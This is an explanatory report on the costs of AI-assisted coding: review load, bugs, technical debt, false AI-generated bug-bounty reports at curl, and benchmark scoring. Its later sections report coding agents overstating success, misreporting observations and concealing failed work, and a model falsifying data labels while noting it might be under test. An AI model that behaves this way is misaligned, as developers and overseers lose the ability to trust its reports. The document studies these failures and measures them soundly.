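Once developers submit AI-assisted code, the extra work shows most clearly in review. At one company that set out to double its output of pull requests, each reviewer's load also doubled, and the share of changes that received a written comment from a person fell by almost half. It is much less certain how many more faults reached users. Reverts and quick fixes stayed flat at that company, but a vendor's data from thousands of other teams show steep rises in bugs and incidents.

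### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It set no limits on AI use and had many new code repositories, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on what other firms should expect.

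The developers who took up AI early had already been submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have credited AI with a gap that existed before. The researchers instead compared each developer's months with AI to the same person's earlier months, and allowed for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 40% while those colleagues' output rose by 10%, the estimated effect would be 1.4/1.1, an increase of 27%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In a simple form, the equation is

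log y = α + γ + β × AI

Here y is the number of pull requests a developer opens in a month, α is a constant for that developer, γ is a constant for that calendar month, and AI is 1 if the developer used an AI tool and 0 otherwise. The estimate of β was 0.201, which means 22% more pull requests with AI use. In a fuller model that adds a term for how much each developer had used AI so far, the estimated gain is 46% by April 2026.

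The raw increase was larger, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email. Part of that rise occurred among users and non-users of AI at the same time, so the study doesn't establish whether AI caused that part. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't hit the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool by then, reached $856 a month per developer, or about $19 per pull request, including whatever developers spent on wrong answers and retries.

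### Who checked the extra code?

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the pull requests were longer.

The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate there were about 310 at the end, so those shares imply roughly these numbers:

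| What a person did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Among those people did review, the share approved without a comment rose from 56% to 69%. A reviewer may approve without a comment after reading a change closely and finding nothing to say. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a limit on people's time than a sudden improvement in the code.

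AI reviewers took over much of the checking, with their coverage rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The study doesn't measure how many faults they found or how many false alarms they raised.

After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They drew 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the delay came from busy reviewers and not from extra repair work. Most of the delay was probably waiting time that required little extra attention.

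Not all of the additional review work can be attributed to wrong answers, since reviewers have to check correct code too. Reviewers can't rely on an agent's own summary to decide which changes to read carefully, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed.

### Why did reverts and quick fixes stay flat?

If reviewers were letting more faulty code through, we would expect developers to have undone or repaired more of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs of this in two places.

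Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Within seven days after an AI-authored pull request was merged, the developer who opened it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which a fault in the earlier code wouldn't explain. Developers were apparently busier at those times. The researchers estimated the remaining difference at 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after fourteen, and either could easily be due to chance.

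The hopeful interpretation is that AI-assisted changes were no more likely to be faulty than earlier ones. AI reviewers may have caught faults that people used to catch, or the newer models may have introduced fewer. AI-authored pull requests also merged about as often as others by the same author. If the lighter review had let through many obvious faults, somebody would surely have reverted or patched some of them within two weeks.

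The other interpretation is that people noticed fewer faults, or noticed them too late for these tests. In the billing example, another engineer made the repair at least six weeks after deployment. The follow-up test would miss that repair because it covers only two weeks and only the original author. The engineer also corrected the code instead of undoing the change, so no revert would appear. The researchers had no records of incidents or customer complaints and no access to the company's issue tracker.

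Another of their results fits the gloomier interpretation slightly better. With AI use at its April 2026 level, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many pull requests for bug fixes as they would have without AI, compared with 2.1 times as many for features and 1.8 times as many overall. The researchers can't tell whether developers were using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or were repairing new ones. They also sorted pull requests by title, and AI tools write more regular titles than people do, so some of the apparent growth in fixes may come from the wording.

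AI-authored pull requests were about six points less likely to be reverts, meaning pull requests that undo an earlier change. This has little bearing on how often AI-authored changes were themselves undone later. The difference may arise simply because developers don't need AI to revert a change.

Even if the error rate stays flat, merging more changes lets more errors through. Suppose one change in 100 contains a hidden error. A company that merges 1,000 changes then gets 10 errors, and one that merges 3,100 gets 31. If each escaped error takes up L = 1,000 minutes, the additional 21 take up 350 hours. The 2,100 additional changes may well be worth that time, but a chart of the revert rate would not show those hours.

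Some of the added work never reached users. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the paper describes as a slight change. Applied to the average developer's output, however, those rates mean that unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to nearly seven. Some were probably discarded work, but others may have been quick experiments, which take little time to throw away when an agent writes them.

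On balance, the study is good evidence against a sudden jump in faults that people notice quickly, which is all that He, Agarwal and colleagues claim. To learn about slower faults, the company could ask experienced engineers to recheck a random sample of the silently approved changes. It could also trace each production incident to the change that caused it.

### What did Microsoft's rollout measure?

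Microsoft's 2026 study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found 24% more merged pull requests among adopters. It counts a pull request as a success if it merges within 28 days, but doesn't measure defects, rework or the load on reviewers.

The researchers took active engineers who used an agent in the week of 5 January 2026 and forecast how many pull requests they would have merged without it, based on colleagues who never used one. The true gain in merged pull requests could plausibly lie between 14.5% and 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found a change of −1%, close to the zero expected if the method works. They also compared engineers with themselves. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks with three days of agent use than in weeks with none, and 50% more in weeks with five or more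 days. The researchers treat this as an association, since easier weeks could also explain it.

A count of merged pull requests doesn't show how much prompting each one took. One senior developer at Microsoft said that coding assignments often needed five to ten prompts to clarify the request, then several more to report errors, and that each round took 10 to 15 minutes. The developer didn't mind, because the wait left time for meetings and reviewing other people's code.

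The authors work for Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes one of the two agents, and they acknowledge that this may have shaped their questions and interpretation. The choice of measure matters more here than any bias in the arithmetic.

### Does AI leave code that is harder to change?

Even correct code may be so tangled that the next developer needs longer to change it or makes a mistake in doing so. Programmers call this problem technical debt.

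*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for technical debt in 806 open-source projects whose files showed that someone had set up the Cursor editor. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't adopted Cursor, again using difference-in-differences. Most adoptions took place between August 2024 and March 2025. The team worked at Carnegie Mellon University with public funding and cloud computing credits from Google.

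The projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. The effects on the code lasted longer. SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it, issued 30% more warnings about possible faults and poor style. Its complexity score, which reflects how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%.

Neither warnings nor complexity counts wrong answers, since a warning can be a false alarm and complex code can work correctly. Much of the increase also came from the projects having more code. When the researchers accounted for size, they found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings, and complexity was only about 9% higher than in comparable projects.

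Complexity seemed to slow later work. By the study's coefficients, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added in the following month by about 22%. But complexity would have to rise to more than four times its original level to cancel Cursor's effect on output, so it can't fully explain why the early gain vanished. He, Miller and colleagues think many developers became frustrated and stopped using the tool. The gain at Microsoft, by contrast, showed no clear sign of fading over four months. Microsoft's engineers had newer tools, and the Microsoft study followed people who were using them, while the Cursor study followed whole projects in which some developers may have stopped using Cursor.

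Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied nearly the same method to projects that had started accepting pull requests from coding agents. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. In the 117 projects that had already used AI editors, complexity rose without a measurable change in the number of commits (saved sets of changes) or lines added, so the increase is harder to attribute to growth alone. The researchers warn, though, that some of these projects already differed from their matches before adopting agents, which weakens the comparison.

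A complexity score is useful only if it predicts how long people will take to change the code. *Echoes of AI*, by Markus Borg and colleagues, measured that time directly in a two-part experiment in late 2024. First, 39 developers with AI and 37 without it added a feature to a Java web application. Then 75 other developers each received one of the finished versions at random and extended it without AI. The median time to extend the code was 136 minutes if it had been written with AI and 173 minutes if it had not. This 37-minute difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for code written with AI.

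The experiment found no penalty for later developers, but it could have missed a moderate one. With 75 people, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half the participants took breaks, and many of them had to estimate their working time afterward.

More importantly for the cost of wrong answers, Borg and colleagues passed on only code that met the acceptance tests, which check whether the program does what the task requires. Many participants in both groups started the task but never submitted a valid solution. The second developers were extending code that worked, so their times don't show how long it takes to repair code that doesn't. They were also new to the code, whether or not AI had helped write it. The original developers never returned to their code, so the study can't detect the loss of understanding that Balepur and colleagues found among students with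 an agent.

Borg works for CodeScene, which makes one of the code-quality measures in the study, and several coauthors work for Equal Experts, a software consultancy. CodeScene sells maintainability tools and would have benefited from a finding that AI code was hard to maintain, so it is more credible that the study did not find this.

### Bugs and incidents in vendor data

The largest published increases in bugs come from Faros, which sells a platform for measuring engineering work. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams over two years. According to Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, the report tracks teams as they moved from low to high AI adoption. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, median review time grew about fivefold, and 31% more pull requests merged without any review.

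The 9% and 54% figures are both increases, although Osmani writes that the defect rate per developer went from 9% to 54%. In Faros's figures from June 2025, quoted by the blogger Dubach, bugs had risen by 9% at teams with high AI adoption. The 54% increase comes from the later report. The "31% more" merges without review is also an increase, not the share of changes that went unreviewed. If that share had been 10%, it would now be about 13%.

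Faros's bug figures are at least consistent with one another. Faros reports 28.7% more bugs per pull request and 54% more bugs per developer, which together imply that each developer produced about 20% more pull requests. Most of the increase in bugs would then come from more bugs per pull request, and the rest from more pull requests.

The figures for incidents, which are failures in running systems such as outages, are less consistent. Faros reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9%. If both described the same totals, pull requests would have had to fall by 54%, yet Osmani says developers merged considerably more of them. Faros may have averaged the teams' individual ratios, in which case a few teams with very few pull requests could push up the result. The increase in monthly incidents is easier to interpret and much smaller than the "3X Incidents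 per PR" that Faros uses in its publicity.

Later figures are worse on most measures. Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* reports that monthly incidents rose 125.4%, bugs per pull request 43.9%, and the average time to resolve an incident 25.8%. The increase in merges without review was 76.3%, up from 31.3% six months earlier. Even so, Faros says individual changes may be safer than when teams first adopted AI.

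As a team adopts AI, it may also grow, launch a product or start recording bugs more thoroughly, and AI itself can help people find and report old bugs. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all of this to AI. Faros also has something to gain from alarming results, because its customers are managers who want to know whether AI is harming their software.

Rework is even harder to measure. Faros reports an 861% increase in code churn, which the blogger Velosa, in *AI Writes Most of Your Code Now. That's the Problem*, defines as the ratio of lines deleted to lines added. By that definition, an 861% increase would raise churn from 5% to 48%, for example. The increase might reflect discarded work, but developers also delete obsolete code during ordinary maintenance. GitClear, which sells analytics on code changes, examined 211 million lines and linked AI tools to as much as nine times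 the usual churn. Neither figure measures how many of the deleted lines were wrong or how long anyone had spent on them.

Vendors and researchers can disagree even on merge rates. LinearB, another analytics company, found that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human ones, according to the podcast site Brapodd. At the company with the doubling target, He, Agarwal and colleagues found about equal rates when they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month. Without that restriction, AI-assisted changes may look worse because different people submit them, or because people use AI on different tasks.

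### What does DORA add?

DORA, a Google research program, publishes an annual report on how well organizations deliver software. Two of its measures come close to counting escaped errors. According to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), the change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, and the rework rate is the share that teams had not planned and made only because of a problem in production. The correction to the Indian billing dates would count toward the rework rate.

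According to the blogger Kao (2026), DORA's 2025 report again found that AI adoption was associated with less stable delivery. Kao calls the instability "measured" and the productivity results self-reported. But the report drew on about 5,000 survey respondents and more than 100 hours of interviews, according to TechTarget, so the instability result also depends on what people knew and remembered about their teams' deployments. DORA also expressed its effects in standard deviations, which are hard to convert into hours. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools, so the instability finding does not obviously serve its interests.

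The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) describes a model from DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment in AI, in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. If a team also went from 100 deployments a month to 150, its monthly failures would rise from five to nine. The post also attributes to the report a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Those figures match Faros's so closely that they probably have the same origin, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

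### Why the results differ

We can compare the sources by how the billing fault would be counted in each if a customer found it after six weeks.

| Source | Commercial interest | Treatment of the billing fault |
|---|---|---|
| He, Agarwal and colleagues | None in the company's results, though the lead author has since joined Microsoft | One more bug-fix pull request, with no link to the original |
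| *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* | Authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools | Two merged pull requests |
| He, Miller and colleagues | None apparent | Missed unless SonarQube flagged the line |
| *Echoes of AI* | Some authors work for a code-analysis company and a consultancy | Missed if the code passed the acceptance tests |
| Faros | Sells engineering analytics | A bug, if somebody logged it |
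| DORA | Belongs to Google, which sells AI coding tools | An unplanned deployment, if the respondent knew of it |

The fault would have a good chance of being recorded as a fault only in the Faros and DORA data, which provide the weakest evidence that AI caused it. The academic studies make better comparisons but measure outcomes less directly tied to the harm. A rise in logged bugs and a flat revert rate can therefore both be accurate.

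*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, suggests that the gains from AI are real on new code but shrink or reverse in mature codebases. Data from the company with the doubling target offer some support. AI adoption was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Old code has more hidden requirements, like the backward-compatibility case in METR's trial, so an AI tool has more ways to be confidently wrong. However, the newer repositories also used more modern programming tools, and the study couldn't separate the effect of those tools from that of the code's age.

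### False vulnerability reports at curl

In the billing example, the company's own staff did most of the additional work. AI output can also take up the time of people who never chose to use it. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, ran a bug bounty on the platform HackerOne, paying outsiders who reported real security flaws. AI made it easy to produce reports that looked expert but described flaws that didn't exist.

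Maintainers can't ignore such a report, because a real flaw could endanger curl's users. They have to work out what the report claims, find the code and test whether the attack is possible. Daniel Stenberg, curl's creator, spoke about the problem at the FOSDEM 2026 conference. According to Michels and colleagues, the false reports took so much of the maintainers' time that Stenberg closed the bounty program after six years.

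A bounty has the same weakness as a test with no penalty for wrong answers, since a valid report earns money and an invalid one costs the sender almost nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a valid report earns $500 and that producing a report with AI takes $1 worth of time and computing. Because someone else does the checking, sending a report pays off on average if its chance of being valid is above 0.2%. If three maintainers each spend an hour on every report, then at that success rate they spend 1,500 hours for each real flaw.

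Closing the program removed the payment, but that payment also rewarded careful researchers, and people can still send false reports hoping to make a name for themselves.

In his talk, Stenberg also praised reports from skilled people who use AI to analyze code and have found deep vulnerabilities that no earlier tool had detected. These people can test a suspected flaw before reporting it, so they do much of the checking themselves and maintainers receive reports they can act on.

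Other projects have set rules for code contributions. The Rust programming language project banned "vibecoded" contributions, meaning code that contributors judge by running it instead of reading it. The Linux kernel project accepts AI-assisted contributions if they are labeled, but somebody still has to check the whole change.

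## How often do coding agents report success when they have failed?

Agents built on models from 2025 and early 2026 often reported success when they had failed. In a test of four models, between 29% and 82% of the patches they submitted were wrong. In another test, agents predicted success two to three and a half times as often as they achieved it. In a sample of real work, 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. OpenAI's own tests suggest that its September 2026 models make fewer false claims about their work, but a model it released in November may have reversed some of that improvement.

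### Five runs, five wrong patches

Mehta gave four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether agents can fix real bugs in open-source software. The tasks came from five large Python projects, ten from each. Every model attempted each task five times, starting from a fresh copy of the code each time, for a total of 250 runs per model. The fourth column shows the share of submitted patches that failed, calculated from the submit and resolve rates.

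| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Submitted patches that failed | Tasks with five wrong patches in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 33% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 29% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 56% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 82% | 33 |

Someone who monitored only whether runs finished would rank GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs. Gemini's failures were also easier to see. In all five runs of one task, it repeated the same search commands until it reached the 250-step limit, without editing anything. These runs wasted computing time but left the developer no patch to check.

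A patch from GPT-5 had a 44% chance of being right. That is above the break-even probability of 36% in the earlier example, where the developer catches every error, but below the 54% needed if one error in five escapes and wastes 240 minutes.

Repeating each run five times would not have exposed GPT-5's errors on 19 of the 50 tasks, where it submitted a wrong patch every time. Random slips would rarely repeat this way. If each run had had an independent 44% chance of success, only about three tasks would have had five failures. Instead, most tasks ended in either five successes or five failures.

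The runs failed together because the agent misread the request the same way each time. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy was converting a type of data without notifying the user. The correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. Claude kept the conversion and worked on a warning message instead, and all five of its patches failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake. Anyone comparing the five runs would have seen that they agreed and might have taken that as a sign they were right.

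Mehta also compared GPT-5's wrong patches for these tasks. Two patches for the same task shared an average of 36% of their distinct code elements, compared with 5% for patches from unrelated tasks. This difference overstates the effect of a shared misreading, because two attempts at the same bug will probably edit the same file anyway. The long runs of failures are stronger evidence of one.

Repeated runs help when the results vary. Picking the best of three runs would raise GPT-5's resolve rate from 44% to 58%, but identifying the best one is hard for a developer who has no test for the bug.

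A second model would have exposed some of the errors. On 16 tasks, only one of the four models produced five wrong patches. But the overlap Mehta reports implies that 17 of GPT-5's 19 always-wrong tasks were also among Llama's 33, and all four models failed eight tasks on every run. Changing the instructions made little difference. GPT-5's resolve rate was 46%, up from 44%, when it had to explain the bug before editing. When it had to write a failing test first, the rate stayed at 44%, though the number of always-wrong tasks fell from 19 to 16.

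All 50 tasks were in Python, and the agents used a basic program that let them do little besides run commands. The study also treats submitting a patch as a sign of confidence. It did not examine what the agents wrote about their patches, so some patches might have come with a useful warning.

### Bugs that were already fixed

Mehta ran a second test in which the right response was to change nothing. For ten of the tasks, the correct fix was already in the code when the agent started, but the agent still received the original bug report. A careful agent would try to reproduce the bug, find that it no longer occurred, and stop.

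Each model edited the code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. GPT-5 edited least often, submitting an empty patch in 40% of its runs. Checking an unnecessary edit wastes a developer's time even if they reject it, and accepting it gives the team more code to maintain and possibly a new fault.

The test counts any change as a false action. An agent that only added a test to keep the bug from returning would fail, although a developer might welcome it. The paper doesn't report how many of the edits broke anything. Fifty runs on ten tasks also provide less information than fifty separate tasks would, especially if agents tend to act the same way on each run of a task. A bug report implies that there is something to fix, so a prompt that explicitly allows the agent to change nothing might produce fewer edits.

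### How well do agents predict their own success?

Overconfidence would matter less if agents could identify the patches most likely to fail, because developers could then concentrate on those. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose fixes average 107 lines across four files. One agent wrote a patch, and a second agent running on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. The reviewer could read and search the code but couldn't run it.

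In a variation, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The bug-hunting averages below come from adding the paper's overconfidence figures to the actual success rates.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average prediction, ordinary review | Average prediction, bug hunt | Ranks a correct patch above a wrong one, ordinary review | Same, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
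| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 55% | 64% |

The last two columns show how often a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary reviews were barely informative.

When reviewers hunted for bugs, their predictions came closer to the actual success rates but were still 20 to 40 points too high. The share of failed patches given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. One failed patch added a book identifier to the list of fields that a library website retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave this small, plausible change an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

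It is less clear that bug hunting helped separate good patches from bad ones. With GPT-5.2-Codex, estimates fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on wrong ones, so the gap between them barely changed. Statistically rescaling the ordinary estimates gave better calibration than the bug hunt. With Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on wrong patches than on correct ones, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The bug hunt also cost more, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

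A developer can't tell which patches to check from calibration alone. A reviewer that gave every GPT-5.2-Codex patch a 35% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated on average, but no threshold could separate the good patches from the bad ones. A tool that answers some requests and abstains on others needs estimates that differ between its successes and failures.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before and during the work. Before starting, agents with read-only access to the code predicted success rates of 70% (GPT), 99% (Gemini) and 64% (Claude). These estimates separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, perhaps because a plausible patch is reassuring, but again the differences could be due to chance. During the work, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point. It fell by similar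 amounts whether or not the attempt eventually succeeded, so a drop in confidence was a poor reason to stop the agent.

Using a reviewer from another company did not solve the problem. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave GPT's patches 91%. A reviewer that could run the code might do better, but it would still need tests that cover the fault.

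### False claims in reports of real work

Developers rarely ask an agent for a probability and are more likely to rely on the message it writes at the end of a job. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied these messages in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradict or don't support it.

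To find out what types of false claim occur, the researchers started with 1,221 passages that others had labeled as inaccurate reports. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake, which left 395 claims. Two of the researchers independently compared the agent's claims with the commands, files and test output in its records, and the team could classify 339.

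| Type of false claim | Share of the 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69% | The agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should start normally. It hung when the user tried it. |
| Misreported observation | 13% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files, but the folder held 10. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12% | The agent named one audio component as the cause of a silent playback, though its checks had not singled that component out. |
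| Misattributed evidence | 8% | The agent reported that a fix was in a pull request that had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one type. Few of the described cases involve invented work. In another case of overstated success, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed.

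*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) suggests a reason for this pattern. An agent running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 20 tasks in business software by writing code. It almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. One rule was to order only from American vendors, but the agent's code selected vendors with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names. A misspelled field name would have caused an error message, but an order from the wrong country would not. The agent therefore got plenty of feedback on whether its code ran but very little on whether it did the right thing. This is a small case study, but the explanation also fits the plugin that passed its test and then hung.

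To estimate how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. One researcher checked the claims in 435 reports against the records, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those reports contained two or more.

The 37% is the share of reports with at least one wrong claim, not the share of tasks the agent failed. One wrong file count in a long report would be enough to include it. The 69% for overstated success covers only claims that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so multiplying the two figures wouldn't give the share of all reports that overstate success. Users may be more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a mistaken explanation.

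The sessions also come from developers who agreed to log their conversations and share them in public repositories. Companies with private code and stricter reviews might get different results. Sessions that developers gave up on and whose output they threw away might never have reached the collection, and these could easily have had more false claims than average.

In 286 cases that users challenged, the study found that dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.6 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These figures leave out the time users spent reading, testing or thinking, so they don't measure the users' own work. But they do include time the agent spent finishing work it had skipped, some of which would have been needed even if its first report had been accurate.

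Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in the random sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Asking the same model to find unfaithful claims, without the program, caught 60%, with 79% of alarms correct. Even this simpler method was much more informative than the reviewers' estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' test, though it used a newer model and the task was different. Judging a patch means working out how the code will behave, whereas checking a claim can be as simple as noticing that no test supports it. In the billing example, the agent reported that the bug was fixed for every customer after testing only New York, London and Berlin. This type of check could flag that claim even if nobody had thought to test India.

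### Do newer models make fewer false claims?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, includes a test called Coding Deception, which measures how often a model's final message misrepresents its work, such as when the model claims to have run a check it never ran. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Its rate was nearly eight times that of GPT-6 Sol, which is cheaper than Astra.

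OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to provoke dishonest reports, so the rates in ordinary use should be different. The fourfold reduction also doesn't show how often models report dishonestly, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 4% to 1% are both fourfold. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5 or GPT-5.2-Codex, so dividing Mehta's failure rates by four wouldn't give a valid estimate for today's models.

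In a simpler test, each model had a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool was broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of its final messages, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. Developers need the same kind of warning when an agent can't run the tests, though the task here wasn't coding.

The improvement was smaller on more ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past conversations and had each model produce the next turn, with another AI model simulating the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehavior, which includes overclaiming success, in 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns and 13.6% of GPT-6 Astra's. This is a 30% drop, but the totals include other types of misbehavior, so false claims alone could have fallen by more or less than that.

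Some outside evidence is consistent with this. According to the system card, the evaluation company Apollo Research gave the models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified them in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. But Apollo also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the setting, so Apollo doesn't consider the low rate substantial evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

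The trend may already have partly reversed. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) cites the technology site The New Stack as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra concealed failed coding work twice as often as the model OpenAI compared it with. Owen notes that the headline doesn't name that model. If it was GPT-6 Astra, and the test was comparable to Coding Deception, GPT-6.2 Astra would still misreport its work half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Anthropic reports a related problem with its Mythos 5.1 model, which follows instructions to assert falsehoods more often than recent Claude models do. However, agents that falsely report a finished job usually haven't been instructed to do so.

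A lower rate of false reports saves less time if developers respond by checking less. For example, if 40 of 100 reports are false and developers miss a fifth of those, eight go unnoticed. If a better model makes only 10 false reports, but developers trust it more and miss four fifths of them, eight still go unnoticed.

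## Do current evaluations charge for a wrong answer?

Most coding benchmarks don't deduct points for a wrong answer. An agent gets zero on a task whether it submits a faulty patch or admits it couldn't find a fix. The AA-Omniscience benchmark does deduct a point for each wrong answer, but it asks for isolated facts instead of working code. Neither measures how much time a developer loses to a wrong answer.

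### Pass-or-fail scoring

Mehta's tasks come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 problems reported in open-source projects on GitHub. The scoring program applies an agent's patch and runs the project's tests. The agent gets one point if the tests pass and nothing if they fail. It also gets nothing if it submits no patch, even if it explains that it doesn't understand the bug.

Under this rule, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. A patch with a 2% chance of being right adds an average of 0.02 points, while submitting nothing adds none. In Mehta's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted a patch in 97% of runs and fixed the bug in 65%. If it had withheld every wrong patch, developers would have had 32 fewer faulty patches to check per 100 runs, but its score would still have been 65%.

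Allowing extra attempts rewards guessing even more. Counting the best of three attempts raises GPT-5's score from 44% to 58%, but three attempts at each of 100 tasks would also produce about 168 wrong patches, which the score doesn't reflect.

The same is true well beyond coding. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their 2025 preprint, examines ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors can get 5 or 6, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know".

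One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. That isn't a penalty for wrong answers either, because a model that got every question wrong and gave each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

### The case for stating a penalty

Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why language models still make things up. Their account begins with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern a model could learn. In a simplified mathematical setting, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model with no further training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

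Developers can reduce these errors with further training, but they often judge the result by its accuracy on benchmarks. A model that guesses when it is unsure will outscore one that knows just as much and admits its doubts. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
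| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess when unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower only because it answered fewer questions.

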